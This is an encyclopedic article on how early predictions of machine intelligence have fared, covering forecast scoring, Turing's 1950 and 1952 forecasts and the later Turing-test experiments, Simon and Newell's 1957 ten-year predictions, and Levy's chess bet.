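# How early predictions of machine intelligence have fared

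## What these predictions claimed and how they can be scored

Predictions of machine intelligence are statements about whether, when and how machines will come to do the intellectual work that people do. The British mathematician Alan Turing published one in 1950, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, and computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have added hundreds since. Human-level AI, which recent writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do this work about as well as people do. Some forecasters expected it in a decade or two, while others held that no machine would ever achieve it.

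Many of the predicted dates have now passed, but the forecasts are still hard to check because few forecasters specified how to decide whether their prediction had come true. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) could extract a date for human-level AI from only 95 of 257 collected predictions.

### Milestones, human-level AI and minds

A milestone is a single checkable achievement, such as beating the world chess champion or proving a named theorem. People usually agree afterwards whether it happened. Human-level AI is a far broader claim, and no single achievement establishes it. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, could only play chess. Machine mentality, the claim that a machine has thought, understanding or experience, is different again, since a machine might do all the work of an office without experiencing anything.

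Old forecasts combine these claims, often because the forecaster took one as evidence for another. A forecaster might reason that chess requires thought, so a machine that plays good chess must think, and a machine that thinks will soon do everything else. Each step is open to doubt, and the prediction about chess can be right even if the others are wrong.

Predictions that machines will have minds are hard to score by observing behaviour. In his 1980 Chinese Room argument, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese well by following a rule book for manipulating the characters. The man doesn't understand his own answers, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. As Armstrong and Sotala point out, even a machine that behaved exactly like a human would not refute this argument, so no test of behaviour can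 show someone who accepts it that a machine has a mind.

Armstrong and Sotala still try to derive a checkable prediction from Searle's argument. Someone who accepts the argument should expect an AI project based on modified human brains to be more likely than one based on algorithms to produce something that seems conscious, because it is easier for a conscious thing to seem conscious. That may be so, but Searle did not make that forecast, and Armstrong and Sotala accept that an author may reject such a prediction. The method is risky for a historical record because it is easy to credit a writer with a milder claim than the one he published.

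### Kinds of forecast, and the grounds for them

Armstrong and Sotala count anything that constrains our expectations of the future as a prediction. Their 2014 follow-up with ÓhÉigeartaigh, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, counts every falsifiable statement about future AI. Both definitions include claims that have no date.

Dated forecasts, or timeline predictions, are the familiar kind. One example is a 2011 claim that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. This had not happened by 2021.

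Conditional forecasts are predictions of what will happen if a condition is met. Armstrong and Sotala divide them into scenarios and plans. One scenario is the economist Robin Hanson's argument that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. One plan is a proposal to build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. A conditional forecast can't be scored as a success or failure until its condition is met, so a forecaster can keep the forecast open indefinitely by making the condition vague enough.

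Impossibility claims belong to a mixed category that also includes general statements about the field. One working machine is enough to disprove an impossibility claim, but no number of years without such a machine can prove it.

The predictions differ more in their grounds than in their conclusions. A causal model derives a result from known facts, as physics does, so the result changes if the facts do. AI has had few such models because nobody has understood well enough what produces intelligence. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without that understanding. The standard example is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which held for decades. A forecaster who takes the outside view puts AI into a class of supposedly similar cases and expects it to behave like the others.

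Much depends on who chose the reference class and why. Armstrong and colleagues suggest checking whether the pattern would survive if history had gone slightly differently. They try this on a model by Hanson, which treats larger brains, hunting, agriculture and industry as a series of revolutions and uses their timing to estimate when the next will come. Industry might have come much later if Europe had lacked coal, or much earlier if the ancient Greeks had begun it. The timing therefore looks accidental, and so does any date based on it. Moore's law does better, since it is hard to think of anything that would have broken it short of the end of technological civilisation or perhaps of the free market.

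Philosophical arguments mostly support impossibility claims. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that no machine can equal a human mind. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a sentence, in effect "there is no proof of this sentence", that is true but that the system cannot prove. Lucas argued that people can see that the sentence is true, so they are not such systems. Armstrong and Sotala reply that he tacitly assumes a real program on a real computer is more like an ideal reasoner, which can derive everything derivable, than like a fallible person. Nobody has written down a Gödel sentence for a human being, so it is unknown whether people could recognize that their own was true. The argument still supports a weaker forecast, that self-reference will cause problems for people building advanced AI.

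Finally, some predictions rest on personal authority. An expert's judgement may fill gaps in an argument, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that it may be the best tool available in such a difficult field. But they think eminent people speaking outside their own subject, such as physicists, historians and chief executives, will generally do no better than anyone else. Real forecasts mix these grounds freely, and a curve on a chart is often persuasive because of who drew it.

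### Scoring a probability

Suppose that in 1970 a forecaster gave a 50% probability to human-level AI by 2000. The year came and the machine did not. A common measure of such a forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for forecasts of the weather. Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In its usual form the score is

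(*p* − *o*)²

and this forecaster gets (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A rival who had said 90% would get 0.81, and one who had said 10% would get 0.01. Anyone who wrote flatly that the machine *will* exist by 2000 has in effect said 100%, and gets 1.

Squaring the error ensures that a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. If she believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

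The miss does not show that 50% was wrong. The forecaster said that arrival and non-arrival were equally likely, so the score would have been 0.25 either way. One can test a forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, but only with many forecasts. About half of the things to which a well-calibrated person gives 50% should happen.

Even one miss is some evidence that a forecaster is overconfident. In a simple example, half of forecasters are calibrated and half are overconfident. Events given a 50% chance happen half the time for the calibrated forecasters and a tenth of the time for the overconfident ones. One miss lowers the chance that a forecaster is calibrated from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. Five misses in a row would lower it to about 5%, provided the questions were unrelated. Twenty people who all gave 50% to human-level AI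 by 2000 missed on the same event, so it would be a mistake to count them as twenty separate failures.

In *AI #194*, a late 2026 issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Mowshowitz complained that people were preparing to call anyone who saw a real chance of upheaval in 2027 "discredited" if the year passed quietly. He wrote that these forecasters should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance, while others were 99% sure Clinton would win. Mowshowitz shares the worries of the people he is defending, but his reasoning is right as long as they stated probabilities and did not change them afterwards.

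### What to establish about an old forecast

Most early forecasters gave no probability, and a score alone would in any case leave out much of what is worth knowing. A fair judgement needs:

- the exact wording, because "may" hardens into "will" in the retelling, and a remark about chess becomes a remark about the human mind;
- the date of the forecast and the date at which it fell due, if it had one;
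- the grounds, since a trend that later broke and a hunch that nobody could check fail in different ways;
- the outcome, under a rule that the forecaster would have recognised, including how late the event was if it came at all;
- the route, meaning whether the machine that did the thing worked as the forecaster expected.

The last of these is easy to overlook. Someone who predicts the right year for the wrong reason was lucky, and that is no reason to trust the next date they give. Forecasters have mostly chosen between two routes to machine intelligence.

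### Symbolic AI and machine learning

Symbolic AI dominated the field's early decades. Programmers wrote down knowledge as symbols and explicit rules for manipulating them. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules of the form "if the organism has these features, it is probably this bacterium" to recommend treatment for blood infections. An engineer can read such a program and see why it gave its answer. Its weakness is that people have to write the rules, and they cannot write down most of what they know, such as how to recognise a face. Disappointment with such programs contributed to the AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell.

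In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure that fits the program's behaviour to data. Today's systems are neural networks, which contain very many adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and changes each number slightly to reduce the error. A large language model first learns this way to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and is then trained further on conversations and on tasks with checkable answers. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, and researchers can recover them only partly. Programs with hand-written rules are still used where exactness matters. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts "fuzzy and statistical" AI models with Lean, a programming language whose checker tests mathematical proofs by strict logical rules.

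### What machines could do by the end of 2026

The strongest systems of late 2026 were built with machine learning, and some of their results would have satisfied many early forecasters. People disagree about whether the systems amount to human-level AI.

One much-quoted result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 earlier in the year, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September it tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models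 and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. On a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and condensing long sessions, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Newspapers compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still a very large jump.

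Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize wrote, in a comment on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize, whose benchmark this is, nevertheless declined to call the model AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. TNW quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Parity on the benchmark is compatible with that judgement because the benchmark consists of closed games with fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize notes that the real world is not like that.

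Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaking for himself, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. OpenAI also sells AI models, and Nvidia sells the chips they run on. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how the term's meaning has loosened since it was confined to technical papers.

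Mathematics has provided a result that depends less on definitions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified it a day later, after running several independent checkers.

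Hardly anyone had expected AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. Some forecasters had expected the full hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050. The same article treats this as another prediction that was overtaken, but a solution in 2026 is consistent with it because it came before 2050.

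Even this milestone is hard to resolve, because it is unclear whether a machine proved the theorem or a man did so with a machine. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard believes no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay Alpöge, and its president said the rules dated from before AI.

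The same generation of systems also has odd weaknesses. In *AI #196*, which also covered the proof, Mowshowitz called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. *AI #197* judged GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor released in November, to be more intelligent but in many ways less useful. These are one heavy user's impressions, but they bear on the definition because human-level AI has to do people's work generally, not only its hardest parts.

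The dispute makes no difference to most of the old forecasts. Nobody argues that a machine matched people across the board in 1978 or 2000, so forecasts for those years failed whatever one thinks of Astra. The dispute does matter for forecasts of dates in the later 2020s, and for predictions that machines would never match people.

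## Alan Turing's forecasts of 1950 and 1952

Turing's 1950 forecast is more specific than most later ones because he gave a date, a size of computer, a test and a pass mark. He made it in the paper that introduced the Turing test, and later writers have often confused the forecast with the test.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. They answer questions by typewriter so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The woman tries to help the interrogator. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and if asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long.

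Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he describes the version that modern tests follow, in which a man also replaces the woman and the interrogator has to choose between a machine and a man.

The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764, giving 105621, which is too low by 100. A machine that never made such mistakes would soon be identified. Turing accepted that the game was in this respect unfair to machines, which might think in a way very different from ours. He replied that the unfairness would not matter if a machine played well anyway. Success would therefore be some evidence that a machine could think, though failure would not prove that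 it could not.

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. To meet this standard, a machine has to fool interrogators in three games out of ten, fewer than the five it would fool if they couldn't tell it from a person and had to guess. Turing also predicted how educated people would speak of machines by then, which is a different kind of claim.

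*Who are you?*, a November 2026 paper on imitating particular people, separates Turing's forecast from his criterion for the game itself. It assigns the five minutes and the 70% to the forecast alone. The criterion for the game is that the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with the man. Other writers have reversed the forecast, saying Turing predicted that machines would deceive people 70% of the time.

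### Storage and labour

Turing measured storage by the logarithm, to base two, of the number of states a machine can be in, which is the number of binary digits (bits) it holds. There are eight bits in a byte, so

10⁹ bits ÷ 8 = 125,000,000 bytes = 125 megabytes.

The computer he used at Manchester held about 165,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, so he was asking for some 6,000 times as much. He based the figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end, and believed that most of the brain's storage went on visual impressions and very little on the higher kinds of thinking. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. He thought computers were probably fast enough already, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

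Computers reached this storage capacity in good time. Disc drives for large mainframes held 100 megabytes or more in the 1970s, and home computers commonly had hard discs of that size by the early 1990s. Counting discs is fair because Turing included magnetic tracks in his total for the Manchester machine. Even counting only working memory, new home computers commonly had 128 megabytes by about 2000.

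Turing expected the difficulty to lie in the programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. The sum is easy to check:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits.

That is just enough to fill the store, assuming no days off. Turing remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed one.

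### The child machine

Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to simulate an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", in which case the starting program would be short. He thought the first attempt would probably fail, so an experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be quicker because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness would not have to wait for a random mutation to fix it.

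The teacher would use rewards to make the machine more likely to repeat an action and punishments to make it less likely. Turing saw that such signals carry very little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing at the words, and was hit for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the teacher also needed a way to tell the machine things directly, perhaps in a symbolic language. Turing also considered building in a complete system of logical inference, which would have made the machine partly symbolic AI.

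Turing inferred that a machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, and that the machine would make mistakes because learned processes never give completely certain results. Later experience has borne out both predictions. He had tried to teach one small child machine himself, but thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing argued that machine intelligence was possible, but he did not derive the date. His argument was that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, so no special kind of thinking machine is needed. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and most of the paper answers other people's objections. He wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing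 the experiment.

### What he told radio listeners

In May 1951 Turing gave a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, "Can Digital Computers Think?". He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was replying. He said this was only his opinion, with "plenty of room for others". He compared the test to an oral examination conducted in writing, and said the programming would resemble teaching.

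Turing sounded much less hopeful eight months later. The catalogue entry for the Turing Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* records a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, broadcast on 14 and 23 January 1952. Turing described a new version of his test, in which a jury of people who were not experts on machines would question hidden witnesses one at a time. Some witnesses would be human, so that jurors could not safely answer "machine" every time, and the machine would pass if it fooled a considerable proportion of the jury. Newman supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

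The remark is therefore genuine, at least as scripted. No recording survives, and the published text comes from a BBC copy that nobody had checked against the broadcast. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who studied the scripts for IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, quotes the same figure and concludes that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000.

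In 1950, Turing predicted that in about 50 years a machine would fool average interrogators at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. A machine could do that and still be much easier to identify than a man. In the test he discussed in 1952, the jury could ask anything, and nobody mentioned a time limit. That test was harder, so it makes sense that he allowed at least 100 years for it.

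The 1951 talk fits this explanation less well. Turing predicted that by the end of the century it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether answers came from a person or a machine, a standard closer to the 1952 test than to the 70% threshold of 1950. He may have had a short and polite examination in mind, changed his view over the winter, or agreed with Newman in 1952 without much thought. The difference between the tests accounts for most of the gap between fifty years and a hundred, but the scripts don't show that he had worked out a separate date for each.

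### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Regular contests began in 1991, when the New York businessman Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a Turing test and a smaller annual award for the best attempt. At the January 2000 contest at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, judges took a human for a computer ten times and never took a computer for a human. They seem to have been so determined not to be fooled that they suspected everybody. Such suspicion makes the test harder for machines when judges meet the witnesses one at a time, as in Turing's 1952 version. A judge who knows that exactly one of two witnesses is human can't decide that both are machines.

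The next contest took place at the Science Museum in London in October 2001. The annual award went to ALICE, which had also won in 2000. The program, by the American computer scientist Richard Wallace, compared the judge's words with a large stock of patterns and replies written by hand. Turing's fifty years had passed by the 2001 contest, and the programs there fell far short of his pass mark. The main prize was still unclaimed when the contests ended after 2019.

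In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event the university had organised at the Royal Society in London. The program, written by a group of Russian and Ukrainian programmers, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. After five-minute conversations, 33% of the 30 judges thought it was human, above the organisers' pass mark of 30%.

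Critics objected that the persona excused bad English and ignorance. Turing might not have minded, since in 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, and IEEE Spectrum notes that these would include posing as a foreigner. Proudfoot nevertheless denies that the program passed. The organisers took their 30% threshold from Turing's forecast, but his criterion for the game itself is stricter. At best, the program met the forecast fourteen years late, and the result is weak evidence even for that. If ten judges out of thirty are fooled, the true rate could easily be anything from about 20% to 50%, so the program might not beat 30% with other judges.

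### Controlled tests of language models

Large language models changed the results within a few years. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, first used a public website where visitors chatted with a single hidden witness. Their 2023 paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, reported that players took OpenAI's GPT-4, with the most successful set of instructions, for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. Players took the older GPT-3.5 for a human in 20% of games, slightly less often than ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple hand-written rules, at 22%.

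Jones and Bergen (2024) then ran a more careful experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, in which they assigned witnesses at random and registered their plan in advance. After five minutes, participants judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%. The researchers used chance as the pass mark and called this the first robust demonstration that a machine had passed a two-player Turing test. GPT-4 fell 13 points short of the stricter standard of doing as well as a person, but participants identified it correctly only 46% of the time, far below the 70% that Turing had forecast.

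Both experiments used one witness at a time. Jones and Bergen then ran the game with three players, as in Turing's 1950 paper, and first circulated the results in 2025. The interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine, knowing that one was human, and had to say which after five minutes. Nearly 500 people took part, either San Diego undergraduates or paid volunteers recruited online. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that interrogators chose three systems with suitable instructions as the human at least 50% of the time.

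The instructions, or prompt, made a large difference. A "persona" prompt told the model to adopt a particular human character and way of writing. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* reports how often interrogators chose each machine as the human. Subtracting each percentage from 100 gives the rate of correct identifications, the figure Turing forecast.

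| Machine | Prompt | Chosen as the human | Interrogator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | no persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | none needed | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | no persona | 21% | 79% |

Four of the six rows fall below 70%, so both newer models met Turing's forecast even without a persona. They reached parity with people only when given one. With a persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real human far more often than chance would predict, and they could not reliably tell LLaMa from real people. GPT-4.5's result would even satisfy the inverted version of the forecast, in which the machine deceives people 70% of the time.

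The researchers wrote the persona, so they arguably did part of the machine's work. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. This limits what the result shows about the models' intelligence, but the result can still count as fulfilling Turing's forecast. He predicted that people would be able to program computers to play the game well, and writing the instructions is part of that.

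Jones and Bergen later repeated their experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, and the models still passed. A Finnish team expected its language and culture to make the imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the judges' final verdicts in 36 games were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. This met the criterion the team had set in advance, that judges do no better than chance. With so few games, though, the judges' true accuracy when they made a choice might be as high as two in three, which would still satisfy Turing's forecast but fall well short of parity.

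Machines have done much worse at passing as human in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and listeners judged none of them human more than 38% of the time, against 87% for people speaking English and 70% for people speaking Chinese. The systems were not the newest of 2026. The result has no bearing on Turing's forecast, since he had the players type so that their voices would not affect the judgment. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil's bet that a machine will pass a much longer typed test runs until 2029.

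### The objection about gullible judges

Many critics say that a five-minute chat measures little besides how easily people are fooled. The experiments partly support this. ELIZA understands nothing, yet it won almost a quarter of its games. In the 2023 study, players explaining their decisions mainly cited the witness's writing style (35%) and its social and emotional manner (27%), and seldom cited signs of intelligence. Players who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting them, so the score depends partly on the judges. Bergen says the models in the latest study won by making human-like mistakes, and he doubts that Turing had this sort of intelligence in mind.

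Gullibility alone would not produce these numbers. Interrogators who believed anything would have had as much trouble with ELIZA as with GPT-4.5, but they correctly identified ELIZA as the machine 77% of the time. They also had to choose between two witnesses, so a credulous interrogator could not accept both as human. Interrogators who were guessing would have chosen GPT-4.5 as the human in about half of the games. They chose it in 73%, so they were using some cue that GPT-4.5 displayed more strongly than the people did.

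So the judges did discriminate, but by a standard of humanness that a machine can now exceed. The test therefore measures something about the machine, though critics can still object that it measures resemblance to a person in casual conversation rather than the ability to think. Bergen accepts this when he says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The objection has little force against the forecast, because Turing specified an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning, and his forecast should be judged on the event he described.

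### Hardware, date, test and method

Turing correctly predicted that computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits would exist by 2000, but he apparently underestimated how much storage the imitation game would require. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At the usual 16 bits each, they occupy 6.5 × 10¹² bits, about 6,500 times his figure, though within the range he quoted for the whole brain. He misjudged speed by far more. The model performs roughly two operations per adjustable number, or about 800 billion operations, for each fragment of a word it writes. At a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of the Manchester computer, one fragment would take 25 years. A much smaller program might play as well, but the small programs in these contests and experiments, such as ALICE and ELIZA, did not.

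Turing's date was wrong, even allowing for his having said "about" fifty years. The first good evidence that a machine could do what he described comes from GPT-4 in 2023, 73 years after his forecast, or from the 2025 tests if three players are required. Either way, it took about 50% longer than he expected.

There is no longer serious doubt that the event happened. GPT-4.5 cleared the pass mark by 43 points. But the pass mark was modest. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, missed it by only seven points in the three-player game, so a forecast that a machine would just reach 70% was less bold than it sounds.

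Turing's 1952 forecast is harder to resolve because he never said how long the jury could take or how many jurors the machine had to fool. If matching a person in open conversation for 15 minutes is enough, machines did it some 27 years before the earliest date he allowed. If he meant questioning by people with unlimited time, none of these experiments has tried it. On the easier reading, his 1950 forecast was too early and his 1952 forecast was too late. He expected at least half a century between the weak result and the strong one, but the gap was about two years.

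Turing's most accurate predictions were about method. Engineers trained the successful programs instead of writing them by hand and, as he foresaw, understand only part of what those programs do. Rewards play a role in the training, but most of the information comes from text. Programs with hand-written replies, the approach he had thought too laborious, won the Loebner awards around 2000 but did not advance beyond that.

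The likeness to a child is loose, however. Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1 on some 15 trillion fragments of text, many thousands of times more language than any child hears or reads. Turing was also undecided whether to begin with an abstract activity such as chess or to give the machine sense organs and teach it spoken English, perhaps by pointing at things and naming them. He recommended trying both.

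## Simon and Newell's four ten-year predictions

Seven years after Turing's paper, the American social scientist Herbert Simon set machines a much shorter deadline. On 14 November 1957, in Pittsburgh, he addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to the running of organisations. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, a colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who also worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years:

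- a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as "possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- most psychological theories would be computer programs, or "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like.

By November 1967, when the ten years ended, the predictions about chess, theorems and psychology had plainly failed, and the one about music had come true only on a generous reading. Simon also made a separate claim in the talk, that machines already thought.

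### What programs could do in 1957

Simon and Newell based the predictions on a theory of how people solve problems. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the main passages. A well-structured problem can be put into numbers and solved by a known and practicable calculation. Most of an executive's decisions can't be solved this way. A sick-leave policy, for example, consists of words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. People handle such problems by judgement, and Simon and Newell thought they had found that judgement works by heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the search for an answer without guaranteeing one. A computer can follow rules of thumb too, so they expected it to solve problems that no known calculation could.

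Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw of RAND. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem to be proved. It first tried to produce the theorem by substituting symbols in an axiom or an earlier theorem. If that failed, it looked for a simpler statement from which the theorem would follow, and tried to prove that instead.

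*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes a test of the Logic Theorist on the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. The program attempted them in order and could use each theorem it had proved in later proofs. It proved 38. About half the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon compared the difficulty of the proofs to that of high-school geometry.

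The same experiments contained a warning. Newell and colleagues noticed that the time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each extra step in a proof. With all the earlier theorems available, the program proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. With only one useful earlier theorem, it needed three steps and fifteen minutes. Two more steps had made the work 90 times as long, or about 9.5 times as long for each step. At that rate a proof of ten steps would take

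10 seconds × 9.5⁹ ≈ 200 years.

A single theorem is a weak basis for estimating a growth rate, but success with such short proofs was clearly little evidence about the long proofs that important theorems need.

Simon's other examples were a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that was designing small electric motors to customers' specifications, and another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He told his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Newell and Simon's better-known General Problem Solver, which compared the current situation with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference, was at most work in progress at the time. Their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is catalogued with the date 30 December 1958, more than a year after the talk. Simon also cited the speed of research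 in the field, but he and Newell had begun their own work on it only in the autumn of 1955, so he was extrapolating about two years of progress over the next ten.

### Chess

Newell, Shaw and Simon were writing a chess program. It considered moves that served particular goals, such as protecting the king, and chose one that was good enough instead of looking for the best. Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who worked on similar models of chess players, admits in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* (2001) that the program never played well. Hans Berliner, who later became world champion at correspondence chess and wrote a strong chess program, had already read about the program when he heard the prediction. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes his reaction: "I laughed, because I knew too much about chess".

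Progress over the next ten years was slow. By 1962 students of the computer scientist John McCarthy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a program that took five to twenty minutes per move. In a match that began in late 1966, it lost 3–1 to a program from Moscow. The American program examined only moves that looked plausible, as a person would, while the Soviet one examined every legal move to a small depth. In 1967 another MIT program, Mac Hack, became the first to enter tournaments against people, where it played like an ordinary club member. It beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, but no program was a threat to serious players when Simon's deadline passed.

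At a party in 1968, McCarthy lost a game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and told Levy that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that it would not. Other researchers joined McCarthy's side and raised the stake to at least £1,000. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that no program was good enough to be worth a formal match until 1977.

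The deciding match took place in Toronto in August 1978 against CHESS 4.7, a Northwestern University program that ran on one of the fastest computers of the day. Chessprogramming wiki records that Levy drew the first game, won the next two and lost the fourth. He then won the fifth, which agrees with the final score of 3.5–1.5 in The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. Levy mostly played quietly and waited for the program to drift into a bad position. In the game he lost, he chose a sharp, tactical opening, which suited the machine.

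In 1973, Levy made his own prediction that he would win the bet, and would still win if it were extended by ten years to 1988. He was right, though only just, since the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989. He also wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, because he had seen no new ideas in more than twenty years. That forecast held for 24 years. Levy was right that there were few new ideas, but the old ones worked once machines were faster.

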